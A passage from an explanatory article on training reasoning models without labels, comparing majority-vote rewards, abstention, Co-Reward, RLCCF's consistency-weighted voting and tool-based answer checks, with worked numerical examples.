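Abstaining without the penalties did worse than the plain vote on both tests, presumably because it left the model too little to learn from. Combining abstaining with the penalties did best on AIME, although the gain of 5.8 points amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems.

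The method can also abstain too often. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, the same model scored 29.5% with the method and 31.6% with the plain vote. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to correct answers written with different precision or in different forms, which split the vote.

Abstaining adds no information from outside the model. It would filter out the scattered error above, where 15 has 30% of the samples, but keep the false majority, which has 60%.

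### Asking for a second source of agreement

Co-Reward, a stricter safeguard described by He and colleagues, holds one vote on the original question and another on a rephrased version. A solution gets one point for matching the winning answer in each vote, so it must match both for full credit. If the same model writes the rephrasing, the second vote adds no outside information.

Another method, RLCCF, brings in outside information by pooling answers from several models. It weights each model's votes by how consistently that model gives the same answer, which can make a wrong answer win. Suppose the correct answer is 25. One model answers 15 ten times out of ten, and two others each answer 25 six times and scatter the rest among different answers. A plain count favors 25 by 12 votes to 10. With the weights, 15 gets 10 × 10 = 100 and 25 gets 6 × 6 + 6 × 6 = 72, so the method picks 15.

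In the weak-to-strong setting, the teacher is the obvious second model, but its agreement with the student is weaker evidence of correctness once the student has trained on the teacher's labels.

### Checking answers with a tool

A tool can reject an answer no matter how often the model gives it, and its checks don't become less reliable as the model grows more confident. He and colleagues list tasks where checking is much easier than solving. A program can test a proposed integral by calculating values at several points, run code against test cases, or check a formal proof in the language Lean. Liao and colleagues, who counted the false majorities on MATH-500 and AIME, propose adding tool checks to test-time reinforcement learning.

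An experiment by He and colleagues tested self-judged training on Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target. Two small Qwen3 models trained on 4,000 puzzles and judged their own solutions. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200 but recovered and stayed above 50%, and accuracy kept rising. This shows that self-judgment can work when checking needs only simple arithmetic. It is weaker evidence for outside checks, because the model in training gave the verdicts, and the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts.

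For word problems, a tool also depends on someone stating the problem correctly. If the model leaves the 2 out of its equation for the roommates problem, a program that tests answers against that equation will accept 15.
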